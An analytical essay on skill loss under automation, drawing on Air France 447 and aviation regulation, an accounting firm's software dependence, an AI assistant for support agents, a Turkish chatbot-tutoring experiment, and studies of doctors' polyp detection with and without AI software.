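In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 randomly selected pilots from a European airline fly an approach on raw data. Long-haul pilots strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots did, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience or the time since flight school. *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a second analysis of the same flights, shows that more experienced pilots can have less recent practice. The long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but had made only three or four landings in the previous month, while the short-haul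 first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and had made 16.

The two groups flew different aircraft, the long-haul Airbus A340 and the smaller A320, which could explain part of the gap. Haslbeck and colleagues doubt that it explains much, because Airbus designed the two to handle alike. The long-haul pilots were also older on average within each rank. The case that lack of practice is the main cause rests on several imperfect studies with similar results. Another of these, *Diminishing Skills?* (Gillen, 2010), found that 30 airline pilots flew basic instrument manoeuvres below the standard for an American airline licence. None of the studies followed the same pilots as their practice declined.

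### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The evidence in the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigators, the BEA, is more complicated than the common account that the pilots had forgotten how to fly.

The captain was resting and two co-pilots were at the controls when the airspeed sensors were blocked, probably by ice crystals. The speed readings became unreliable for about a minute and the autopilot disconnected. The crew needed to hold the aircraft's attitude and engine power steady until the readings came back. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain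 returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected but did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the trouble began.

Some of this came from a lack of skill, probably more because the co-pilots had never acquired it than because it had faded. They had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude, or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. They had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew a stall was coming. At cruising height the margin before a stall warning is much smaller. They could not learn these skills through ordinary work because the autopilot flies the cruise, so automation contributed to this never-skilling. Some skill may also have faded, since an internal Air France review had found that some long-haul pilots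 had poor handling abilities.

The instruments made things worse. The aircraft's computers had detected that the airspeed readings disagreed, but they displayed no message saying so. The flight director's bars vanished and reappeared, and may have prompted the pilot to keep the nose up. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the system then rejected the angle readings the warning depended on. So deep in the stall, correctly pushing the nose down could restart the warning, and pulling it up could silence it. At least twice, the pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling up.

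The BEA also looked at earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings. Those crews often failed to use the correct procedure, and some treated stall warnings as false alarms, but they did not stray far from their flight path. The sharp pull on the controls set this flight apart. When Casner's 16 pilots faced blocked airspeed sensors in the simulator, 14 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. The comparison favours them, though, because pilots expect trouble in a simulator.

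For collective oversight, the decisions made before the flight matter more than those made in the cockpit. Air France, Airbus and the safety authorities all knew that ice could block the sensors. They considered the risk under control because crews had a procedure to follow. Nobody had properly tested that safeguard, and they had not noticed that crews repeatedly failed to follow the procedure. French inspectors checked roughly one Air France flight in 4,000, and crews generally behaved well when an inspector was on board.

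### The regulators' response

In January 2013, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, issued a one-page safety alert titled *Manual Flight Operations*. The alert reported that an analysis of flight data had found more errors in manual handling. It encouraged airlines to give all their pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when the workload was low. But it suggested doing so outside the high-altitude airspace where aircraft fly with reduced vertical separation. Pilots who practised this way would maintain their landing skills but would not learn to handle an airliner at 35,000 feet.

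In 2016, three years after the FAA asked for more manual flying practice, the Transportation Department's Inspector General found that the agency had no process for ensuring that pilots who learn to use and monitor automation also stay proficient in manual flight. The FAA was also poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually, so it could not tell whether they were practising more (Gan and Gan, 2026, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*).

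According to the FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), new rules required American airlines to train pilots to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings and to recover from stalls, among other manoeuvres. These are close to the skills that the Air France co-pilots lacked. For everyday flights, the FAA still only encouraged manual flying. It suggested that pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals when conditions allow, but told airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless they had scientific evidence for them.

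*Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), notes that some airlines require full automation except during take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain height. EASA recommends more hand-flying practice in training and, where feasible, on ordinary flights, but does not require it. The agency also wants airlines to assess the conditions for hand-flying more carefully than the FAA's 2022 guidance suggests.

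Airlines could count how often pilots fly by hand, because the aircraft already record it. But measuring practice can discourage pilots from doing it. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis*, from the aviation training press, includes a comment that pilots are afraid of flying outside the set limits and showing up in the airline's monitoring data. Leaving the autopilot on is the safest way to avoid that.

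### Reactor operators and the shift minimum

According to Gan and Gan, American nuclear regulators require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter to keep an active licence. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before returning. Each year, every operator also takes an operating test and practises specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

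Reactor operators may have a quota partly because the required hours are ordinary shifts that somebody has to work anyway. A quota for manual flying would require pilots to turn off a precise autopilot with passengers on board, and a pilot who was behind on hours at the end of the month might do it in bad weather.

But Bainbridge's point about operators who watch a stable plant applies here, because an operator learns little about handling a fault from 56 quiet hours a quarter. Those hours probably do keep the operator familiar with the current state of the plant and the people running it, and the simulator sessions and the annual test have to cover the rest. Gan and Gan offer the rules as an example of a regulator setting a minimum amount of practice, but they give no evidence that operators who meet it catch more faults.

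The minimum practice required of airline pilots may be too low. In the United States, a pilot must have made three take-offs and three landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days. At their average rate, the long-haul pilots in Haslbeck's study would have made seven to ten landings in that time, easily meeting the requirement, yet they flew noticeably worse than their short-haul colleagues. To set the minimum properly, a regulator would need to know how quickly the skill fades and how good the person has to be when the automation fails. Gan and Gan attempt this calculation for automated checking in general.

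### What other occupations lack

These remedies depend on licensing. A regulator can require pilots and reactor operators to practise because it can stop them from working if they don't. Lawyers, doctors and accountants have licences too, but they rarely have to show that they can still do the job without their software. Most programmers and customer-support agents need no licence. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to act. But, as Gan and Gan point out, it does not specify how those people should stay competent once AI does the routine work.

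Simulators ought to be the easiest part for other professions to copy. Staging an engine failure takes a machine that reproduces a cockpit and its motion, but a law firm can test its lawyers by adding a few contracts with known gaps to their usual work. Because the lawyers wouldn't know which contracts were tests, the firm would also avoid a weakness that the BEA found in airline training, where pilots more or less knew which failure was coming and never experienced the shock of a real one. Grading the lawyers would be harder, because two good lawyers may disagree about whether a clause was necessary, while everyone can see whether a pilot stayed on the approach path.

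Accident investigation is what most occupations are furthest from having. Searchers recovered the Air France recorders from the ocean floor 23 months after the crash, and the BEA later issued 41 safety recommendations. A missing clause in a supply contract may cause a dispute years later or never come to light. If there is a dispute, the two companies will probably settle in private, and nobody will ask whether the lawyer who approved the draft was out of practice. The FAA issued its 2013 alert because someone had analysed flight data and found a rise in handling errors, but a regulator of contract lawyers has no comparable data to analyse.

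Aviation moved slowly even with licences, simulators and investigations. More than three years passed between the Air France crash and the FAA's first alert, and the European advice is still optional. Offices change their AI tools much faster than airlines replace their aircraft.

### If pilots are losing skill, why is flying safer?

Both regulators accept that automation has made flying safer. EASA writes that it has contributed substantially by making routine procedures more precise and leaving less room for error. This is a serious objection to the view that fading skill is a disaster in itself.

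But skill can fade while safety improves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that pilots who fly mostly by hand meet 100 dangerous situations in every million flights and mishandle 5% of them, causing five accidents. Automation then cuts the dangerous situations to ten, but the pilots are out of practice and mishandle 10% of them, causing one accident. Passengers are right to prefer the automated airline, even though its pilots are twice as likely to mishandle a dangerous situation. They would be safer still if the pilots kept their old skill, which would halve the remaining accidents.

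Aviation supports the four-step argument's claim that less practice weakens the ability to work unaided, at least for navigation and diagnosing faults. It counts against the assumption that nothing can make up for the loss, because on most flights the automation more than makes up for it. But airlines achieved their safety record with two trained pilots in every cockpit and regular tests of both, so we can't infer from it how safe flying would be if pilots' skills declined much further.

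An autopilot also has a narrow job, and when it can no longer do that job, it usually disconnects and sounds a warning. An AI system that drafts contracts gives no such warning when it leaves out a clause. The closest case to this in the cockpit studies is the lagging altimeter with the alerting system switched off. But the pilots who followed it eventually heard an alarm from a separate device that sounds when an aircraft strays from its assigned height.

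## Two offices: accountants who forgot and support agents who learned

For seven years, accountants at a firm in Northern Europe relied on software that was almost never wrong. They found out how much they had forgotten only after their employer replaced it, when the tax agency and clients began asking questions. This account comes from interviews in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023). By contrast, customer-support agents at an American software company got better at their jobs with an AI assistant, and some of the improvement seems to have lasted when the assistant was down.

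### What the accounting software did

The accounting firm, which the researchers call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units keeps the books for other companies. One of the unit's harder tasks is accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings, vehicles and machinery. When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over several years in its accounts rather than counting it all in the first year. Accountants call this depreciation. In AccComp's country, the rules for a company's accounts differ from the rules for its tax return, so the accountant has to keep two sets of depreciation figures and reconcile them.

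Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it writes off €10,000 a year for ten years. The tax rules let it deduct a quarter of the remaining value each year, or €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second. After two years, the machine is worth €80,000 in the accounts and €56,250 for tax purposes. The accountant has to record the €23,750 difference and keep it up to date. If a client owns hundreds of assets and nobody records the differences for a few years, the resulting mismatch is very hard to trace.

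The law changes often and gives little practical guidance on which figures belong on the tax forms. Accountants learned by working through cases, so much of what they knew was tacit.

In 2008 AccComp bought specialised software for this work. The accountants entered each asset's purchase price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation, matched the two sets of figures and produced a report laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied text for answering questions the tax agency might ask. The vendor updated the software whenever the law changed.

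### Seven years without a reason to worry

AccComp took some precautions. It made one accountant the software's "key user", who attended outside courses and passed the lessons on to the team. Anyone could also press a key to see how the software had arrived at a figure, but the accountants rarely did. One of them, whom the researchers call Amy, recalled tuning out during the internal training because the software already took care of whatever the trainer was explaining. Another, Mary, pasted the suggested answers into replies to the tax agency without thinking much about them. The accountants were still legally responsible for the tax reports, but submitted them without further checks.

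Nobody noticed the loss because nothing went wrong. Before 2008 the reports often contained errors or unclear entries, and the accountants routinely dealt with the tax agency's questions about them. The questions were a nuisance, but the accountants probably learned from them what they had misunderstood. Once the software removed the errors, the questions nearly stopped. Managers saw the same staff getting more done and never assessed what the accountants still knew about fixed assets.

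In 2015 senior managers decided to run the whole company on one accounting system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, and the managers didn't realise how heavily the accountants depended on the old one. The key user disliked the decision and soon left. The remaining accountants had to do the fixed-asset work in Excel.

Some months later, the tax agency and clients started asking about balance sheets that didn't match. Nobody had recorded the differences between the two sets of depreciation figures. Amy said the team hadn't known that the old software recorded them, or that anyone had to. The mistake is much like that of the lawyer who reads a contract carefully but doesn't notice a missing clause. AccComp had to bring in consultants from the software's vendor to trace the differences and correct the reports, and a client asked how it could trust the firm's figures.

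The accountants then taught themselves the task again. They worked backwards from old client files to see how the software had reached its results, and studied the law and the software's manual. Managers made outside training compulsory and had the team write its own manuals. By mid-2017, about two years after the switch, the team's skills were clearly improving.

Collective oversight weakened less than the firm's own expertise. The tax agency and the clients noticed the problem, and the vendor's consultants knew how to fix it. Even inside AccComp, the head of the unit knew fixed-asset accounting well and was surprised to find that her staff did not. A similar loss would be much harder to repair if the tax agency's staff had come to depend on the same software.

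### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss with two feedback loops. An accountant with a burdensome task can make it easier by getting better at it, which takes a long time, or by handing it to software, which helps at once. After she hands it over and nothing goes wrong, she becomes complacent, so she pays less attention to the steps, stops keeping up with the rules and checks less of the output. As her skill fades, the task becomes harder to do by hand, which gives her even more reason to leave it to the software.

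In the second loop, the software frees up hours, the unit gets more done, and managers see no reason to insist on training. The accountants then have even less reason to pay attention. Since skill is hard to measure directly, the researchers suggest that managers watch for earlier signs, such as whether people still follow the steps of the calculation, keep up with the rules and examine the results.

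This account is plausible, but it comes from one firm. The researchers interviewed 16 people, only four of whom had lost the skill themselves. The interviews began in November 2016, so people described the years with the software from memory, and nobody had tested the accountants before or during those years. The researchers came across the loss by chance while studying automation more generally. A firm whose accountants used similar software for years and kept their skills would not have attracted such a study. Professional accountants who looked at the model found it relevant to their work, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that each link in the loops is real.

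Some of the accountants may also have had little skill to lose. Amy and Mary joined the department around the time the software arrived and had never known the subject as deeply as their colleague Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years by 2016. Their case is closer to never-skilling. Sue is the clearer example of deskilling because she had extensive experience with fixed assets and still felt unsure how to do the work once the software was gone.

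The case also does not show that AccComp was wrong to automate. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers the software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard. The tax reports were better while the software was running, and the harm came when the firm removed it without knowing everything the software did.

### An assistant trained on the best agents

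The data on the second office is much better. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a company that sells business software to small and medium-sized American firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines. Chats lasted about 40 minutes on average, and agents spent much of that time working out what was wrong.

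The assistant was a version of OpenAI's GPT language model that a separate AI company had trained further on records of earlier support chats. The records included how each chat turned out and whether the agent was a top performer. During a chat, the assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents. Only agents saw the suggestions, and they could use, edit or ignore them.

The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, and only two people ran these sessions, so members of the same team started at different times. The researchers could therefore compare the change in an agent's results after getting the assistant with the change over the same months among agents without it. They also adjusted for each agent's time in the job. Simply comparing agents with and without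 the assistant would have overstated its benefit, because those who got it had already been resolving 2.0 problems an hour, against 1.7 for those who never did.

The assistant raised the number of problems its 1,636 users resolved per hour by 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained about 30%. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents got no faster at resolving problems, resolved a slightly smaller share of them, and received slightly lower customer ratings.

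A novice can score well by pasting in good replies without learning anything. To separate learning from copying, the researchers looked at outages, when the assistant stopped making suggestions for a few minutes to a few hours. During large outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished their chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before they got it. The gain was small for agents who had used it for one month and larger for those who had used it for three. It appeared only among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start. Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer that agents learned by trying the suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

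The outages are the study's best evidence that agents learned something, but that evidence is weak. The researchers couldn't tell whether an individual chat had solved the customer's problem, so they measured only how long it lasted, and an agent can finish quickly by giving a bad answer. Chat length fell more during outages than when the assistant was working, which suggests that the chats in those hours were unusual in some way. Agents who followed the assistant's suggestions closely may also have been faster learners to begin with.

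The researchers also compared agents with their own earlier chats, so the result is about people who had already done the job without AI. We learn little from it about newcomers who had the assistant from their first day. This gap matters more for the training pipeline, because those newcomers are most at risk of never-skilling.

A newer field experiment strengthens the case for measuring whether problems get solved. *Generative AI at Work* found no sign that faster chats led to fewer solved problems on average. But *Generative AI in Action* (2026) tested an AI assistant in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba and found that it improved agents' interactions with customers without improving how well they resolved the underlying problems. The assistant also disrupted the work of the top performers.

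### Who keeps the know-how

Good support agents have a lot of tacit knowledge. They ask more questions before diagnosing a problem and know how to calm an angry customer, but few could write down exactly how they do it. The AI company didn't need them to, because the model learned the patterns from their chats, much as record-playback captured a machinist's movements. The assistant then suggested similar replies to every agent who used it.

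Brynjolfsson and colleagues found signs of this transfer in the chats. Among agents using the assistant, the similarity between the least and most skilled agents' chats rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. A single agent's chats scored about 0.67 from one month to the next. The researchers call the result suggestive, since the mix of customers' problems may also have changed.

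The company gathered what its workers knew, a process Braverman would have recognised. He expected this to leave workers less skilled, but the least skilled workers here seem to have gained skill.

But the company can now keep some of a good agent's know-how after the agent leaves, because it stays in the model. According to industry estimates, about 60% of contact-centre agents leave their jobs each year. Depending on the contract, the model may belong to the employer or to the AI company, but it doesn't belong to the agents. The top agents supplied many of the examples the model learned from but gained little from the assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ask whether companies should pay workers for this kind of data.

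Top agents followed more and more of the AI assistant's suggestions, even though their chats got slightly worse. If they stop coming up with their own replies, later versions of the model will have fewer good new examples to learn from. The researchers saw no decline of this kind, but their data cover only a few months of use for most agents. One manager told them that some contact centres already have skilled workers review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. For now, contact centres can give this oversight job to people who learned the work without AI.

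By 2015 the vendor's staff understood the depreciation rules better than some of the AccComp accountants who were legally responsible for applying them. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence gives a vendor more bargaining power and its client less control over its own operations.

### Finished answers and hints

The accounting software delivered a finished report, while the support assistant made suggestions that agents still had to judge and use. This difference is one possible reason the accountants forgot and the support agents learned. An experiment at a high school in Turkey comes close to testing this explanation.

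*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, students practised problems on material they had already covered and then took an exam on it without help. During practice, one group had only their notes and textbook. A second could also use a GPT-4 chatbot that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a guided tutor, which used the same model but had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

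On the practice problems, students with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher than students without AI, and those with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than the students who had never had AI, while the guided group did about as well as them.

According to The Hechinger Report, students often just asked the chatbot for the answer. Bastani and colleagues also found that the students didn't realise they had learned less, as happened with the accountants.

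The chatbot's mistakes may have caused some of the harm, because a student who practises with a wrong solution can learn the wrong method. The guided tutor was less likely to make mistakes, since its instructions contained the correct solutions. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of how much work each chatbot left to the student. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did in 2023, which should reduce the harm from wrong answers but gives students even less reason to do the work themselves. FutureEd describes a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, as part of a growing body of evidence that students use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

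AI help with mathematics doesn't always have this effect. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help on mathematics* reports that, in a study of 274 people, those who received help written by ChatGPT improved by 17%, while those who received none improved by 1.85%.

The accountants fit the pattern of the Turkish experiment fairly well. Like the students who asked for answers, they got a finished product and didn't have to work out how to produce it. The support agents are harder to explain. Their assistant wrote complete replies that they could paste into the chat, so it was more like the unrestricted chatbot than the guided tutor. Yet the agents who followed it most closely were the ones who seemed to learn. Perhaps this is because an agent who pastes in a good diagnostic question still sees how the customer responds, while a student who copies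 the answer to an equation sees almost nothing of how to solve it.

How much practice workers still get probably matters at least as much. Even on a normal day, the assistant made no suggestions in 30% to 40% of chats, and agents followed only about 38% of the suggestions they received. So the agents kept doing much of the job themselves, and they often found out within minutes whether a reply had worked. Bessen's weavers learned to run power looms under similar conditions. The accountants no longer did the calculations, and once the tax agency stopped asking questions, they had no regular way to find out what they didn't understand.

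The two cases also differ in length. AccComp's accountants used their software for seven years, while the support study followed most agents for only a few months after they got the assistant. Sue, at least, would probably have done well if someone had tested her in her fifth month with the software.

### Would the agents catch a wrong suggestion?

The support study shows that agents did their jobs better with AI, but it didn't test whether they could catch the AI's errors. Suppose a customer writes that he can't track his employees' hours on business trips. Only the premium version of the software has this feature, so the agent needs to find the fault if he has that version and tell him to upgrade if he has the standard one. An AI assistant that gets the version wrong might suggest half an hour of troubleshooting for a feature he never bought. An agent who knows the product will notice the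 mistake, but one who has mainly learned to write warm, clear replies may pass it on to the customer.

That risk is worth taking seriously because some of the clearest improvements were in how agents communicated. Their English became more fluent, customers treated them better, and requests to speak to a manager fell by almost 25%. Requests may have fallen simply because agents were giving better answers. But asking for a manager is one of the few ways a customer can challenge a wrong answer, and people may be less likely to challenge one that sounds friendly and confident.

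Agents ignored most of the suggestions, so they weren't pasting them in blindly. But the researchers didn't measure whether the suggestions they ignored were worse than the ones they used. The most skilled agents should have been the best at rejecting weak suggestions, but they used more suggestions over time while the quality of their chats slipped. This looks more like automation bias, or people saving effort, than lost knowledge. The assistant also cut chat times by 15% on the kinds of problem an agent had seen least often, where the agent had the least experience to check suggestions against, compared with 10% on the most familiar kinds.

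Just as a law firm could plant faulty contracts, a support company could plant wrong suggestions in chats with simulated customers and count how many the agents send. It would compare agents who have never used the assistant, agents who got it after learning the job, and agents who have had it since their first day. It could then switch the assistant off, show the same agents similar replies without saying where they came from, and ask which ones are wrong. If the agents who have always had the assistant do badly on both tests, they probably never learned enough to spot the errors.

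A trial with programmers learning an unfamiliar code library came closer to such a test because it included questions about finding bugs. AccComp could have run a simple version of the test in any of its seven years with the software by deleting the depreciation difference from a practice report and seeing whether anyone asked where it was.

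## Colonoscopy: do doctors detect less after working with AI?

Four Polish clinics came close to running the test that AccComp never ran. They gave experienced doctors software that marks growths in the bowel, but kept it switched off on some days. On those days, the doctors found growths in fewer patients than they had before they had the software. Lenharo's Nature news story *Is AI ruining our skills?* (July 2026) reported that reliance on AI degrades physicians' abilities. But studies from Norway and Japan found no such loss, and AI is only one possible explanation for the Polish result.

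### What the doctor and the software look for

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel, then draws it back over several minutes while inspecting the lining on a screen. The doctor looks for small growths called polyps, especially adenomas, the polyps that can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. According to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Colorectal Lesion Detection*, doctors in routine practice miss 20% to 26% of adenomas, most often tiny or flat ones.

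Computer-aided detection software is trained to recognise polyps using large collections of labelled bowel images. As the doctor works, it draws a coloured box around anything suspicious in the camera picture. The doctor still decides whether each box marks a real polyp. The doctor also steers the camera, so the software cannot mark a polyp hidden behind a fold unless the doctor looks there.

The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer or die of it, as the gastroenterologist Jason Dominitz explains in GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. Henry and East (2026), in a letter titled *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*,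 suggest that this is because the rate reflects how thoroughly a doctor inspects the lining. If so, software that points out tiny adenomas could raise the rate without preventing many cancers.

Doctors do seem to find adenomas in more patients when they use the software. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without it. Some studies found no benefit, including one at Zhou's hospital. In the largest study, 42 randomly chosen facilities in the American veterans' health system received the software. Their detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%, while the rate at 97 facilities without it fell from 51.8% to 51.1%.

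It is less certain whether patients get fewer cancers. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* notes that no randomised trial has yet shown a reduction. A conference report covered by the HMP Global Learning Network found that 0.11% of patients developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months after a colonoscopy in the AI era, compared with 0.21% before it. But because the study compared different periods, other improvements in colonoscopy may have contributed to the difference.

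### What happened in Poland

The Polish clinics were taking part in a larger trial of the software. From late 2021, it turned on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the clinics introduced the software with the unassisted ones from the three months after. It left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

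The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average. Before they began using the AI software, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. The detection rate fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

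If AI caused the whole fall, the doctors missed adenomas in about six more patients per hundred than they would have a few months earlier. The missed adenomas were probably less dangerous, because the doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062), and they found cancer in eight patients after AI was introduced and six before. But these numbers are small, so the study could easily have missed a modest change in serious findings.

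### Other reasons detection could have fallen

After the software was introduced, the patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, because the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and only 14.8% of younger ones. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise detection. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But they adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60, so a patient of 61 counted the same as one of 85. The reason for the colonoscopy was also unknown for more than a third of patients.

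A heavier workload is another possible explanation. The clinics did 795 diagnostic colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests that doctors may have been tired or short of time. However, Poland had suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to see more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies, so some of the increase may have replaced screening work that it didn't count. The suspension may have mattered more by changing which patients came in. The study has no figures for how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have shown whether they were hurrying.

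The first period was mostly autumn and the second mostly winter. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as an early signal and lists season, longer-term trends and the mix of cases among the remaining explanations. Data from similar clinics that never got the software would have helped test all of these explanations, because those clinics would have gone through the same winter and the same suspension.

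Zhou also objects that the paper does not make clear whether chance alone decided which patients had a colonoscopy without AI. If staff could schedule harder cases for days with AI, the patients examined without it would have had fewer adenomas to find.

The results from the days with AI also point to a cause other than lost skill. The pooled trials suggest that the software raises detection by about a fifth, so doctors with the same patients and unchanged skill should have reached a detection rate of about 34%. Their rate was 25.3%, lower than before they had any AI. They may have searched less carefully even with the software on, but a change in the patients would more simply explain the low rates on days with and without AI.

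Budzyń and colleagues suspect that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit because the doctors doing the unassisted colonoscopies had already come to depend on it. That may have happened in some trials, but it cannot explain the American result, because detection at the facilities that used AI rose above their own earlier rate, and the comparison facilities had no AI.

### Lost skill or less attention

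Osmani doubts that someone with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks the doctors may have changed their habits instead. An eye-tracking study that Budzyń and colleagues cite makes this plausible, because it found that people's eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software to draw a box around a possible polyp might keep waiting when the software is off.

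A doctor who has just stopped searching the edges of the screen may need only a reminder or a week without the software, but one who can no longer recognise a flat adenoma needs retraining.

In a letter with the same title as the Polish paper, a group of doctors and philosophers in the Netherlands proposed a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation" (van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025). On this reading, doctors spend less effort spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole lining and deciding what to do about what they find. The Polish study did not measure whether this happened. The group still wants hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI off and to separately track each doctor's results with and without it. Omer Ahmad of University College London made similar recommendations in a commentary described in The Decoder's *Doctors detected fewer lesions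 after routinely using AI during colonoscopies*.

In their reply to the letters, the Polish researchers compare their finding to pilots' loss of manual skill, but they call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Norway took the software away

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The analysis covered 5,013 colonoscopies. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study.

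The Norwegian researchers measured the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across, because the national quality registry already records it. Among the less experienced doctors, this rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. It was 36.3% once they no longer had AI, so they appear to have kept about half the gain.

The seven doctors' own detection rates probably changed little. Three of them did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in the last phase, and two of those three had started with the lowest detection rates in the group. If every doctor had returned to their starting rate, the group's rate would still have been about 35.8%, because the doctors with higher rates did a larger share of the colonoscopies. The trial's own analysis, which accounts for differences between doctors, shows almost no change.

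The experienced doctors found such polyps in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards, and none of these differences is statistically significant. Three of the six doctors had a lower detection rate afterwards than before AI, and three had a higher one.

This is better evidence about lasting deskilling than the Polish study, because it followed the same doctors for longer and tested them after they no longer had the software. But although it found no significant change, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as big as the Polish fall. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them may have disliked the software and not used it effectively. Doctors who ignored the software's boxes would have had little reason to lose any skill.

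The fixed order of the phases is a bigger problem for interpreting the newcomers' results. On average, they were 17 months further into the trial in the last phase than in the first. Doctors at that stage might be expected to improve with practice, so an unchanged detection rate could mean that AI did no harm or that it held back their learning. The trial had no group of newcomers who never used AI, so its results can't show which happened. Orzeszko and colleagues, in a 2025 study of past records, found that trainees who started out with detection software did better in later colonoscopies, which is some evidence against never-skilling.

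### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) had the longest follow-up. From 2021 to 2023, a Japanese hospital had the software in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its doctors alternated between working with and without AI. The researchers paired similar patients from the two kinds of room, which left 4,712 patients. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors.

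They kept a running total for each group of doctors, which went up or down after every colonoscopy depending on whether the doctor found an adenoma. This makes gradual improvement or decline visible. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the software arrived kept improving, even in the rooms without AI. Those who had started below 25% showed no significant change in those rooms.

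An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this result reassuring, but noted that the study covered one hospital and left out beginners, and that some of the researchers had helped develop the software. As in Norway, the doctors might have improved over the three years even if they hadn't used AI, and might have improved more. The editorial also says that the fall in detection in Poland was worst among less experienced doctors, although every doctor in that study was highly experienced.

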